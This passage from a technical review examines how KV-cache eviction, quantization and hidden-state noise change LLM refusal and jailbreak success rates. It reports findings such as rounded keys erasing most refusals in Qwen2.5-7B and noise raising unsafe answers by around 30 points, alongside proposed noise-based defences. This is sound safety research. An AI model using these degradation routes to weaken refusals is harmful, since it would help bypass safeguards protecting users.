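RobustKV and Ni and Lao's account of FastKV agree that attention-based eviction removes harmful words first, but they disagree about whether this prevents harmful answers or enables them. Both could be right, depending on how many words are lost. A model that loses a few words of the request may miss the danger and still understand what the user wants, while one that loses nearly all of them can neither recognise the danger nor give a useful answer.

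*The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) found such a middle range in a related setting. It compressed only the cache of the system prompt, which contained ordinary instructions and a defence against revealing them. The models revealed little under light compression, but with more compression they disclosed much of the text while still following the ordinary instructions. Under extreme compression disclosure fell again because the models had lost the text they would have revealed, and a defender who saw only this drop might mistake it for a working defence.

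### AnchorKV

Ni and Lao's remedy, which uses a "refusal anchor", makes FastKV more likely to drop tokens linked to harm. Despite the name, it does not protect entries linked to refusal. They ran harmful prompts and harmless paraphrases through Llama-3.1-8B, averaged the keys at layer 15 for each group and took the difference between the averages as a direction in key space. A token's harm score h is how far its key extends along this direction. A prompt's average score separated harmful from harmless test prompts with an AUROC of 0.996.

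FastKV ranks tokens by an attention score a. AnchorKV ranks them by

a − λā × max(h − θ, 0)

where ā is the average attention score, θ is a threshold halfway between typical harmful and harmless prompts, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first four tokens and the 30% with the highest attention scores are exempt. The table shows attack success under AdvPrompter and the average score on LongBench, a set of 16 long-document tasks on which the uncompressed model scored 49.2.

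| λ | ASR (%) | LongBench |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain FastKV) | 68 | 47.6 |
| 0.3 | 34 | 47.6 |
| 1 | 15 | 47.5 |
| 10 | 13 | 46.6 |
| 100 | 55 | 44.8 |
| 300 | 78 | 43.7 |

The method worked about equally well for λ between 1 and 30, but much stronger penalties undid the benefit. The results come from one model, one random seed and 104 test prompts.

They also fit poorly with the explanation for FastKV's weakness. If the model complied because it had lost harmful words, dropping more tokens with harmful keys should have made it comply more often. Ni and Lao describe another failure, in which a model that has lost most of a prompt's content falls back on stock safety messages such as "I cannot assist". They use this to explain the rebound at high λ, but such messages count as refusals and would lower the measured attack success. The fallback may instead partly explain why moderate penalties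 looked so effective.

Randomly dropping the same number of unprotected tokens at the same layer would have shown how much of the fall depends on the harm direction. It would also have come close to testing random masking. There is also no test on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and LongBench is a poor substitute because its tasks give the model little reason to refuse.

### Refusals that keyword scoring misses

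Ni and Lao counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no stock refusal phrase. Chen and colleagues show how misleading this test can be when the cache is altered. They gave 200 plain harmful prompts to Qwen2.5-3B, each after a system prompt and 2,048 tokens of harmless filler. After prefill, they kept only the first four cache entries and the last 30%. They scored the answers with a list of refusal phrases and with the HarmBench classifier, a language model trained to recognise harmful compliance. The table gives the percentage of prompts scored as refused with the full cache, then with the compressed one.

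| | Refusal phrases | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.0 → 80.5 | 99.0 → 99.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit weights | 99.0 → 87.5 | 99.5 → 97.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit weights | 96.0 → 39.0 | 100 → 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SnapKV instead of eviction | 98.0 → 98.0 | 99.0 → 99.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, official HarmBench prompts | 91.0 → 86.5 | 97.0 → 92.5 |

The success rate of harmful prompts against the compressed Llama model was 61% when measured with the phrase list and 0% when measured with the classifier. A human annotator read 56 answers on which the two methods disagreed and agreed with the classifier on 53. Most were "soft refusals", answers that gave no harmful help but used none of the expected phrases. The model's accuracy on 100 mathematics questions stayed at 50%, so a general breakdown is unlikely to have caused these answers.

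Removing the system prompt did not close the gap, so the loss of safety instructions cannot explain it. Context length mattered much more. Eviction left the phrase count unchanged with no filler and lowered it by only 3 points with 512 tokens of filler.

These results are only partly reassuring, because the eviction removed mostly filler and always kept the request, which came last. Random masking of the user's message would damage the request itself. On the official HarmBench prompts, the classifier also detected a small drop in refusals (p = 0.035).

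It is hard to tell how much of FastKV's apparent weakness consists of soft refusals. The 33-point rise with Mistral-NeMo's prompts is smaller than the 57-point fall in refusal phrases that Chen and colleagues saw in Llama-3.2-3B with no change in the classifier's results. But the effect Chen and colleagues saw vanished without long filler, and FastKV also drops tokens partway through prefill instead of afterwards. Rescoring Ni and Lao's answers with a classifier would show how many are soft refusals.

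As in the RESTA tests, a classifier that detects only harmful compliance cannot distinguish nonsense from a real refusal, while one that detects only refusals can count nonsense as compliance. Researchers who perturb a cache therefore need at least three labels: refusal, harmful help, and neither.

### Refusals lost through rounding

Quantization provides the closest available evidence on small disturbances to every cache entry. With b bits, the software divides the range of the numbers into 2ᵇ − 1 equal steps and rounds each number to the nearest step boundary. If the steps are fairly small, the rounding error has a standard deviation of about 0.29 steps. That is 0.5% of the range at 6 bits, 1.9% at 4 bits and 4.1% at 3 bits. Unlike random noise, the error is the same every time the model processes the same prompt.

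Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested 11 chat models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They took the plain harmful prompts that each model refused with its full-precision cache, and their main measure is the share of these that it answered after the cache was rounded. The table shows this share for 520 prompts, first with one scale for each token's keys or values and then with a remedy suited to the model.

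| | Bits | Refusals lost (%) | After remedy (%) | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 90.3 | 1.9 | First 2 layers unrounded |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 15.2 | 7.3 | Separate scale per 64 channels |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | 51.6 | 7.6 | Separate scale per 64 channels |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | 43.8 | 6.9 | First 15 layers unrounded |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 91.8 | 2.7 | Separate scale per 64 channels |

No single precision was safe for every model. Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at 6 bits, whereas Llama-3.1-8B lost only 1.7% of its refusals at 3 bits and 58.1% at 2. Gemma's loss jumped from 0.8% at 3 bits to 91.8% at 2. The problem also appeared in vLLM, a widely used serving program, where one of the standard 8-bit formats made Qwen2.5-7B lose 30.3% of its refusals, compared with 0.2% for simulated 8-bit rounding with evenly spaced steps.

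Ordinary quality measures did not always reveal a loss of refusals. Mistral's perplexity rose by only 3% at 4 bits, although it had lost 15.2% of its refusals. Qwen's collapse was obvious on these measures. At 6 bits its perplexity rose 1,803-fold and its IFEval score fell from 69.5% to 16.8%, so many of its "compliant" answers may have been nonsense. Xu and colleagues had two people label 200 answers from four models, counting nonsense as refusal, and the automatic judge agreed with them on 94%. This makes a large error unlikely, though only a small part of the sample came from Qwen at 4 bits.

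Rounding the keys caused most of the loss in refusals. Rounding only the keys reproduced 76% to 102% of the lost refusals in eight of the nine models tested. The squared rounding errors were 4 to 87 times larger for keys than for values, so keys do not necessarily matter more for refusal.

A few channels (positions in the key vector) hold far larger numbers than the rest, and a shared scale has to cover the full range. If one channel spans 100 units and another spans 2, a shared 4-bit scale has steps of 6.7 units, which erases nearly everything in the smaller channel. Xu and colleagues argue that some models rely on such small channels for refusal. Giving groups of channels their own scales helped those models greatly, but it did not help every model, and at 3 bits it made Llama-3.1-8B lose more refusals.

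Gaussian noise with the same σ in every channel would cause the same problem, since an amount that barely affects channels with large values could overwhelm those with small ones. A defender should therefore scale the noise to the spread of each channel and measure which layers are fragile. In Qwen2.5-7B, rounding only the first layer to 3 bits removed 68.8% of the refusals. In Mistral-7B, rounding a single layer removed more than 10% of the refusals for 12 of the 32 layers.

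Rounding can push models towards refusal as well as compliance. At 2 bits, Yi-1.5-9B refused 85.2% of harmless prompts, up from 2.0%, while answering 54.9% of the harmful prompts it had previously refused. It had lost much of its ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, as the margin model predicts for strong noise with no preferred direction. The main measure includes only prompts that the model refused before rounding, so it does not count successful jailbreaks that rounding turns into refusals.

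### What to expect from random masks and noise

Light random masking, drawn separately for each head, will probably change little, because other heads keep copies of what one head loses. Hiding the same tokens from every head should have more effect, but random masking lacks RobustKV's tendency to remove harmful words, so there is no good reason to expect the same protection. Losing part of the request could even make attacks succeed more often. Adding noise to keys is more clearly risky, because in some models it may remove refusals at noise levels well below those that degrade ordinary answers. Noise of the same relative strength in values may be safer, but the rounding experiments do not establish this because the errors in keys and values differed so much in size.

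These predictions concern a single answer from an altered cache. Compression produces only one altered cache per prompt, but random noise can produce many, and some may lead to a refusal even if most do not. The compression results do not rule out a defence that uses noisy caches only to look for refusals, as Lin and colleagues do with embeddings, and answers accepted prompts from the clean cache.

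A direct test could use Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, whose refusals differ widely in how easily rounding removes them. Each model would receive 200 jailbreak prompts that succeed against it, 200 plain harmful prompts that it refuses and 200 harmless prompts, half of which sound dangerous. The experimenters would compare five changes to the user's part of the cache:

- hiding random tokens from all heads
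- hiding random entries separately in each head
- deleting the same number of entries with the lowest attention
- adding noise to keys, scaled to each channel
- adding noise to values, scaled in the same way

Hossain and colleagues have a procedure that perturbs keys in chosen layers, heads and positions with a recorded random seed, so much of the software already exists. The experimenters should make each change before the model processes the last prompt token, so that it can affect the first word of the answer. With 20 draws per prompt, they could see whether refusals are common or occasional. A classifier and human readers would apply the three labels to the answers.

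For each noise draw, the experimenters should also record the gap between the logits for a refusing and a complying first word. The gap's average shift from the clean run would give the first measurement of mu for cache noise, and its spread across draws would give s. If the average shift on jailbreak prompts is near zero, a majority vote over noisy caches will not help, and only looking for occasional refusals among the draws could.

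## Choosing the strength: diversity against fidelity

After deciding where to put the noise, a defender must choose how much to add. There should be enough to stop jailbreak prompts from working, but not so much that it spoils ordinary answers. Choosing the strength requires measuring fidelity (how closely the noisy model keeps to its normal answers) and diversity (how much its answers to one prompt differ between draws).

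### Measuring both sides

The most sensitive measure of fidelity compares next-token probabilities. The experimenter takes an answer that the clean model wrote, runs the model over it with and without noise, and compares the probabilities at each position. Both runs must read the same text, because one different word early on would make all later positions incomparable. A common summary is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

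KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(t) log(Q(t)/P(t))

Here P(t) and Q(t) are the probabilities of token t without and with noise, and the divergence is zero when they match for every token. The order of P and Q matters. If noise raises one token from 0.01% to 10% and shrinks the others in proportion, KL(Q‖P) is 0.60 but KL(P‖Q) is only 0.10, because KL(P‖Q) gives little weight to tokens that were unlikely without noise. KL(Q‖P) is therefore more sensitive to wrong words that noise has made likely.

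The KL divergence does not show whether a change matters. An average of 0.01 over 1,000 tokens could come from slight shifts at every token, or from a divergence of 10 at a single token where the answer goes wrong. The experimenter also needs to test complete answers, for example by measuring accuracy on problems with known solutions and using IFEval to measure instruction following. One test is not enough, because the strongest hard noise in RESTA lowered Vicuna's IFEval score much more than its AlpacaEval score.

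The simplest measures of diversity are the number of distinct answers and the share of pairs of answers that disagree. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2025) uses answer entropy, −Σ p(a) log p(a), where p(a) is the share of draws that gave answer a. With logarithms to base 10, ten draws score 0 if they all agree, 0.27 if they split seven to three and 1 if they all differ.

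Comparing free-text answers requires a rule for which ones count as the same. For a jailbreak defence, a natural choice is to label each answer as a refusal, harmful help or neither, so that two refusals in different words count as agreeing.

### Disagreement on the right prompts

High diversity does not make a model robust. A detector based on disagreement needs draws that differ on attacks and agree on ordinary prompts, so noise that makes every answer vary is useless for this purpose.

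*Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs* (Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler, 2026) found that more disagreement between answers did not always bring a larger gain in accuracy. The study perturbed the text of questions, not hidden states, and put Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to several versions of each question to a vote. With equal numbers of runs, the answers disagreed on 37.8% of questions after random spelling errors, 27.4% after paraphrasing and 22.8% when the model answered the original question repeatedly. But paraphrasing raised accuracy over a single answer by 1.8 percentage points, and spelling errors raised it by 1.2. Much of the extra disagreement came from wrong answers.

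Liu and Pourreza's experiments come closer to what a defender wants, because they used noise inside the model to separate questions that it hallucinated on, giving plausible but wrong answers, from questions that it answered correctly. In Llama-2-7B, they added noise to the feed-forward parts of layers 20 to 32, sampled ten answers to each GSM8K problem and flagged the problems with high answer entropy. This gave an AUROC of 76.1%, compared with 71.6% for sampling without noise. The accuracy of the majority answer hardly changed, from 23.6% to 24.1%. Across six models and three sets of questions, noise raised the AUROC by 0.02 to 6.7 points.

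Two details of Liu and colleagues' method affect the strength of the noise. They added the same random vector at every selected layer and token, because independent vectors can partly cancel. If each layer passed its input on unchanged, independent noise at 16 layers would total four times the noise of one layer, and identical noise would total 16 times. They also drew each number in the vector from between 0 and 0.07, so the noise had a mean of 0.035. This constant shift cannot make answers differ between draws, but it could make the model more or less likely to refuse. A defender should therefore test noise with mean zero separately. Liu and colleagues report that mean-zero noise also helped to detect hallucinations.

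Jerge and Evans (2026), in *NoisyCoconut*, used agreement between runs to decide whether a model should answer. The model begins its reasoning by taking its own hidden state as the next input for up to eight steps, instead of writing those steps as tokens. They ran the model five times, adding different noise to the first of these states each time, and compared the final answers. The table gives percentage accuracy by the number of runs that agreed.

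| Runs that agree | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | gpt-oss-20B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 91.3 | 39.1 |
| 4 of 5 | 77.7 | 37.3 |
| 3 of 5 | 62.3 | 36.1 |
| 2 of 5 | 42.6 | 33.3 |

Agreement predicted correctness very well for Qwen, and the results were similar for most other combinations of model and test. For gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, agreement was almost useless on MMLU but worked well on GSM8K.

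The same approach could detect jailbreaks if noise made the model switch between answering and refusing more often on jailbreak prompts than on harmless ones. But noise on hidden states seldom restored a refusal in Lin and colleagues' tests, so noise strong enough to expose hallucinations may be far too weak to expose jailbreaks.

### Internal noise compared with temperature

Temperature also produces varied answers, with almost no extra computation, but it never changes the ranking of the tokens by probability. If three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, a temperature of 2 changes them to 70%, 22% and 7%.

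Internal noise can change the order of the tokens' probabilities. If it raises the logit of the third token by 5 and leaves the others unchanged, the probabilities become 36%, 4% and 60%. A token that the model would almost never have chosen is now the most likely, so it is chosen even if the software always picks the top token. A defender wants this if the token begins a refusal, but in the middle of a harmless answer it could replace a correct number with a wrong one.

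High temperatures do damage differently, by making thousands of unlikely tokens more probable at once. Suppose one token has a probability of 99% and 10,000 others share the remaining 1% equally. At T = 1.8, the combined probability of those others rises to 82%. Software often prevents this by considering only the most likely tokens, such as the top 40.

*Noise Steering for Controlled Text Generation* (Khalid, Shapsough and Zualkernan, 2026) compared the two methods directly. Five small models wrote short Arabic stories for reading tests, 50 in each condition. The noise acted only during decoding and faded as the story went on. The table gives the percentage of stories that collapsed into repetition or nonsense. The temperature column is for sampling at T = 1.8 from the 40 most likely tokens.

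| | No noise | High temperature | Embedding noise | Attention-output noise | Noise after whole layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 0 | 0 | 22 | 28 | 0 |
| AceGPT 8B | 2 | 84 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fanar 9B | 0 | 2 | 22 | 34 | 0 |
| Jais 8B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0 | 50 | 100 | 44 | 0 |

Adding noise after whole layers caused no collapses and made the stories more varied for all five models. However, the stories' quality, which a language model scored out of 10, fell from 5.8 to 5.1 for AceGPT, from 8.1 to 7.0 for Jais and from 4.6 to 3.7 for Phi-4-mini. For Jais, high temperature also increased variety and kept the quality at 8.2, so noise was not always the better choice.

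The differences between the places where noise is added may partly reflect its strength. Khalid and colleagues set σ to 17.5% of the typical size of a number in the hidden states after the layers. If they used the same σ for embeddings, which are often much smaller, the noise was far stronger relative to the embeddings. Strength may also partly explain why their adaptive version of attention noise nearly eliminated collapses. It multiplies σ by the average of each head's largest attention weight, which is always below 1, so the noise is weaker overall. A test with constant noise of the same average strength would show whether the adaptation matters.

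They also tested only one noise strength and two high-temperature settings. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) compares sampling methods more fairly, by varying each method's setting and plotting quality against diversity. Noise has a real advantage over temperature if it gives better answers at the same level of diversity.

Noise and temperature affect the variety of answers in partly different ways. In Liu and Pourreza's tests, the answer entropy from noise alone had a correlation of 0.58 with the entropy from temperature alone, so some questions had answers that were stable under one but not the other.

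### Repeated sampling and voting

Diversity can improve results when one success among many attempts is enough. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, proved a bound for this case. Let F(N) be the share of questions that remain unsolved after N attempts with the original prompt, and D(N) the share with a newly perturbed prompt at each attempt. Then

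D(N) ≤ (F(N) − F(∞))/(1 + C) + D(∞)

where C grows at least in proportion to m²N/(1 + ε). Here m describes how much the perturbations change the logarithm of the chance of failure, and ε limits how much worse any one perturbation may perform than the original prompt. More diversity increases m and tightens the bound, while lower fidelity increases ε and loosens it. The proportionality constant is unknown, so the bound cannot tell a defender which strength to use.

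Suppose the original prompt fails 90% of the time on half of the questions (the hard ones) and 10% of the time on the rest (the easy ones). After ten attempts, 17% of all questions remain unsolved, nearly all of them hard. Now suppose each attempt uses a new perturbation, which makes a random half of the questions hard and the other half easy. A single attempt still fails half of the time on average, but only 0.1% of questions remain unsolved after ten attempts, because almost no question is hard every time.

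In a jailbreak defence, diversity among the noisy answers helps a defender who rejects a prompt if any answer is a refusal, but it also helps an attacker who can keep asking for new answers.

Wang and colleagues tested the theory by adding text to prompts for GPT-4o-mini. Results improved as the added text became more relevant to the question, then declined when it only rephrased or repeated the question. With ideas from four models, the share of problems solved within 100 attempts rose from 78.5% to 87.0% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and from 73% to 79% on a mathematics test. Random noise may not produce the same gains, because ideas from other models can add useful information as well as variety, while noise adds no information. However, *LaDiR* (2025), which generates hidden reasoning steps by gradually removing noise, found a similar rise and fall when the amount of noise changed.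 Doubling the initial noise improved both diversity and accuracy, but tripling it made the process less reliable.

Voting removes most of this diversity. With enough runs, a majority vote almost always returns the model's most common answer, whereas picking the best of many attempts can find a rare correct one. Wang and colleagues found no consistent gain from their perturbations with majority voting on the mathematics test.

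The same thing happens to refusals. If each noisy run refuses a prompt with probability 70%, two single runs give different decisions 42% of the time. Two majority votes, each over 11 runs, differ only 14% of the time. Votes over 101 runs almost never differ, so the defence is nearly deterministic even though every run contains fresh noise.

### Randomness in eviction

Random choices can also improve accuracy when a system has to discard part of its cache. In *Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models*, Qwen3-4B solved 88.4% of GSM8K problems with a full cache. When it kept 512 entries, about a quarter of the usual number, its accuracy depended heavily on how the software chose them:

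| Entries kept | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Highest attention | 64.3 |
| Sampled in proportion to attention | 70.9 |
| Highest score from one fixed random projection | 78.6 |
| Highest score from a new random projection at each eviction | 87.6 |

A fixed rule always deletes an entry just below the cutoff, while sampling gives that entry some chance of being kept. The paper attributes the improvement to a more varied set of kept entries that better represents the whole text.

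Reserving 16, 32 or 64 places for entirely random entries gave accuracies between 63.4% and 65.6%, about the same as the fixed attention rule. The choice of which entries to delete mattered much more. Deleting those whose values had the widest range reduced accuracy to 14.3%, compared with about 53% for random deletion, and the model often got stuck in endless loops of checking its own reasoning. A defender who masks entries at random should therefore consider protecting those with unusually large values.

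Sampling recovered some of the accuracy lost to eviction, but even the best row in the table is slightly below the full-cache score, so these results do not show that random masking improves a model with an intact cache. The experiments did not include jailbreak prompts.

### How small errors add up

A low error rate per token can still ruin many long answers. If noise causes a damaging token with probability p at each step, independently of the other steps, an answer of n tokens stays intact with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives this probability as a percentage.

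| Damaging tokens per step | 20 noisy tokens | 300 noisy tokens | 1,000 noisy tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.8 | 97.0 | 90.5 |
| 0.1% | 98.0 | 74.1 | 36.8 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 4.9 | under 0.01 |

To keep 95% of 1,000-token answers intact, the noise may damage no more than about one token in 19,500. If the noise acts only while the model writes the first 20 tokens, as in RESTA, it may damage up to one in 390 of those tokens. This is a strong argument for limiting noise to the opening of the answer, even though some attacks produce answers that turn harmful later.

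Noise can also fade instead of stopping abruptly. Khalid and colleagues multiplied σ by

½(1 + cos(πt/T))

at step t, which starts at 1 and reaches zero at step T. If damage were proportional to σ, noise that faded over 40 tokens would do as much damage as 20 tokens at full strength. Fading is easy for noise on newly written tokens, but noise on the prompt's embeddings stays in the cache.

The formula's assumption of independent errors is often wrong. A reasoning model may correct a mistake, or one mistake may lead to several more. Noise that stays fixed for a whole answer can also concentrate the damage in a few draws. If one draw in ten damages 1% of tokens and the others damage none, the average is again 0.1% per token, but about 90% of 1,000-token answers stay intact instead of 37%. Measuring the average error rate per token therefore does not replace checking complete long answers.

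### A calibration procedure

A defender can choose the strength in six steps:

1. Measure the typical size of the numbers in the vectors that will receive noise, as the root mean square, and express σ as a fraction of it.
2. Before looking at any attack results, set the largest acceptable loss of quality on harmless prompts and of refusals on plain harmful prompts.
3. Try fractions from about 0.01 to 1, roughly doubling each time. Include zero noise with the same number of runs and the same decision rule.
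4. At each strength, draw at least ten answers per prompt and label them, using jailbreak prompts, plain harmful prompts and harmless prompts that include some dangerous-sounding ones.
5. Discard the strengths that exceed either limit and choose the one that stops the most attacks.
6. Test that strength once on new prompts, with tasks and attack methods that played no part in the choice.

The first step is to measure the noise relative to the hidden state, so that strengths can be compared between models. Jerge and Evans set the length of the noise vector to 20% of the hidden state's length, close to the 17.5% that Khalid and colleagues used. In Jerge and Evans's tests, accuracy stayed within 2% to 5% of its normal level at this strength but fell steeply as the noise grew. However, they added noise to one hidden state, whereas Khalid and colleagues added it at several layers for every new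 token until the noise faded. The defender therefore also has to report how often and in how many layers the noise is added.

The runs without noise in step 3 show how much of any improvement comes from voting. Qwen2.5-7B solved 71.0% of GSM8K problems in a single run, 76.4% with a vote over five runs without noise and 78.2% with a vote over five noisy runs. Voting accounts for 5.4 points of the 7.2-point improvement. The remaining 1.8 points could easily be chance, since these percentages are based on only 900 problems.

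Step 6 requires new prompts because chance usually makes the best of several measured results look too good. Suppose ten strengths all have a true attack success rate of 30% and the defender tests each on a separate set of 100 prompts. The lowest of the ten measured rates will typically be about 23%. Quality scores also vary by chance. An IFEval score near 60% has a standard error of about two points, so it cannot by itself confirm a loss of less than one point. Comparing the answers to each prompt with and without noise gives a more precise estimate of the loss.

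Some of the harmless tasks should require long answers. If a reader finds no damage in 60 answers of 1,000 tokens, the defender can be about 95% confident that noise damages fewer than 5% of such answers. The reader should check for loops, failures to follow instructions and changes of language as well as factual errors. At some noise strengths, Jerge and Evans saw models switch between English and Chinese when answering English questions, sometimes while still reaching the correct result.

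Most of the extra computation goes to harmless prompts, because they usually make up nearly all of the traffic. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack and the defence runs every prompt 11 times, 99.9% of the extra computation goes to harmless prompts. Processing several copies with different noise in one batch saves time, but every copy still requires computation and memory. More copies may also bring little benefit. Going from five runs to ten raised Jerge and Evans's accuracy by 2.0 points and doubled the computation. Kozodoi and colleagues compared methods at an equal number of runs, and a defender should do the same with noise and ordinary sampling. If voting over ordinary samples stops as many attacks with the same loss of quality, there is no reason to add noise inside the model.

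## When noise weakens refusals

Noise inside a model affects how it processes every prompt, including the plain harmful prompts it would normally refuse. If the noise turns some of those refusals into harmful answers, a defence against jailbreaks could make the model less safe. Experiments with noise in the hidden states have repeatedly found that models lose some refusals this way.

### Noise in every layer

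In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani and Scheutz (2025) tested open chat models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They added new Gaussian noise on each pass through the model to the input of every layer at every token, including the embeddings that enter the first layer.

The prompts were plain harmful requests that chat models usually refuse. Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, labelled each answer safe or unsafe. Each measurement covered 12 trials with different random noise. The table shows the average percentage of unsafe answers, with σ in brackets. These averages are recalculated from the individual trials, because a few of the printed averages do not match them.

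| | No noise | Weakest noise | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 5 | 7.8 (0.10) | 31.4 (0.20) |
| Gemma 7B | 6 | 7.1 (0.02) | 25.8 (0.08) |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2 | 3.3 (0.90) | 15.8 (1.0) |
| Llama-3 8B | 2 | 4.5 (0.0050) | 32.2 (0.0075) |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1 | 1.8 (0.0070) | 31.3 (0.0095) |
| Qwen2 7B | 12 | 13.4 (0.0020) | 26.3 (0.00325) |
| Yi-1.5 6B | 30 | 27.5 (0.002) | 35.2 (0.009) |

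The abstract reports a rise of "up to 27%", which must mean percentage points. The largest rise in the paper's formal comparisons is Gemma 2B's, from 5% to 31.4%, which is 26.4 points but more than a sixfold increase in relative terms. The rates for both Llama models rose by about 30 points at their strongest noise, but the formal comparisons use weaker noise for those models.

Refusals can weaken abruptly as noise increases. In Llama-3.1, raising σ by 36%, from 0.0070 to 0.0095, increased the unsafe rate from 1.8% to 31.3%. A defender who finds a safe noise strength therefore can't assume that a slightly higher one is also safe.

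Noise could remove few refusals from two other models, because they already gave unsafe answers to most of the prompts without it. The rate was 70% for Mistral 7B and 71% for a version of Llama-3.1 that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1.

### Limits of the judge and the chosen strengths

Shahani and Scheutz warn that Llama Guard 2 may classify incoherent text as harmful. They avoided noise strengths that made answers incoherent and checked answers by hand, but they give no error rate for the classifier. Llama Guard 2 classified only 1% of Llama-3.1's answers as unsafe without noise, so it seldom misclassifies ordinary refusals, but its accuracy on slightly garbled text is unknown. If noise garbled a fifth of the answers and Llama Guard 2 classified half of those as unsafe, the measured rate of unsafe answers would rise by 10 percentage points even if none of the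 garbled answers were harmful.

Other judges make frequent errors even on normal text. In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared three language-model judges with human labels on 100 answers, and the judges agreed with the humans on only 62% to 79%. Errors that frequent could easily account for Yi's rise of 5 points, but they are less likely to explain a rise of 30 points in answers that people had also checked.

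For most models, the p-values are below 0.001, which shows that the rise doesn't depend on one unlucky draw of noise. But all 12 trials used the same prompts, and the rate without noise was identical in each, so the tests give little evidence of how the rise would differ with other prompts.

The choice of noise strengths is a larger limitation. For each model, Shahani and Scheutz searched for a range of σ in which the unsafe rate clearly changed and the answers were still readable. Their results show that most of these models have some strength at which noise produces readable harmful answers. A strength chosen to protect the quality of ordinary answers might lie below that range.

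Comparing σ across models doesn't show which is more robust either. Gemma-2 27B tolerated noise almost 300 times stronger than Qwen2 did, which Shahani and Scheutz interpret as greater robustness. But Gemma models multiply their embeddings by the square root of the embedding dimension before the first layer, a factor of about 68 in the 27B version. Much of the difference may disappear when σ is measured relative to the size of the hidden states.

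### The Qwen2.5 exception

Qwen2.5 7B never gave readable harmful answers in these tests. As the noise grew, it went straight from coherent refusals to incoherent text or no output. Shahani and Scheutz suggest that refusals were built more deeply into the model because its developers explicitly rewarded harmlessness during reinforcement learning. However, the developers also changed the architecture from Qwen2 and increased the training text from 7 to 18 trillion tokens, so comparing the two models cannot isolate the cause.

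The search may also have missed a narrow peak like Qwen2's in Qwen2.5, because Shahani and Scheutz started with noise levels a factor of ten apart and ran one trial at each. Qwen2's unsafe rate peaked at σ = 0.00325 and had already fallen to 18.8% at 0.0035.

Other experiments have made Qwen2.5 comply. Gu and colleagues added random noise to one layer at a time, and Qwen2.5-7B answered 45% of plain harmful prompts at its most vulnerable layer. The true rate may be lower, because 45% was the highest result among 28 layers and came from the judge that had agreed with humans 79% of the time. The noise was also strong, with a spread equal to that of the hidden state. Still, rounding the model's key-value cache to 4 bits had a similar effect, so Qwen2.5's resistance seems to depend on the kind of disturbance.

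### Fine-tuning depth and mathematics

Shahani and Scheutz also claim that deeper safety training gives no extra protection, but the experiment behind this claim tested mathematics. They trained nine versions of Gemma 2B on GSM8K, varying the number of passes through the data and the number of distinct problems (70, 700 or 7,000, with the smaller sets repeated to make 7,000). The versions started with different accuracies, but most had similar accuracies under strong noise. The accuracies of any group of models will converge once noise has destroyed most of their ability, so this result is weak evidence even about mathematics.

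The third experiment used DeepSeek's version of Llama-3.1 on 15 problems from AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition. Each answer could be up to 16,384 tokens long, and the results with noise are averages of five trials.

| σ | Correct | Arithmetic errors | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.005 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| 0.007 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 10.4 |
| 0.009 | 1.4 | 1 | 12.6 |

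Shahani and Scheutz conclude that reasoning remains largely intact, because the solutions kept their overall structure, but the number of correct answers fell by about two thirds. It had already fallen by more than half at σ = 0.007, a noise level at which the ordinary chat version of Llama-3.1 still gave almost no unsafe answers. The comparison is rough, since the two versions were trained differently and errors accumulate in very long answers, but it does not support the idea that noise removes refusals before it damages reasoning.

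When a defender chooses the noise strength, a limit on the loss of accuracy on long mathematical answers may alone rule out strengths that weaken refusals. The same limit on short harmless questions would be a weaker safeguard.

The noisy model also seemed to correct itself more often. To check this, Shahani and Scheutz gave the model partial solutions that contained deliberate errors. It corrected about 83% of the visible errors with or without mild noise, so the noisy model probably made more corrections because it made more mistakes.

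### Opposite effects on different prompts

In RESTA and Lin and colleagues' detector, noise made models refuse jailbreak prompts that they had answered. The experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Place of the noise | Prompts | Decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESTA | Embeddings | Jailbreak | Vote over ten copies | Refusals more common |
| Lin and colleagues | Embeddings | Jailbreak | Search for any refusal | Refusals return |
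| Lin and colleagues | Middle-layer hidden states | Jailbreak | Search for any refusal | Refusals seldom return |
| Gao and colleagues (random shifts in Vicuna-7B) | One layer, last token of the prompt | Plain harmful | Single run | Refusals lost |
| Gu and colleagues | One layer, every step of the answer | Plain harmful | Single run | Refusals lost |
| Shahani and Scheutz | Every layer and token | Plain harmful | Single run | Refusals lost |

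One explanation for both effects follows from the earlier margin model. Noise may reverse any decision the language model makes by only a small margin, whether to refuse or to give a harmful answer.

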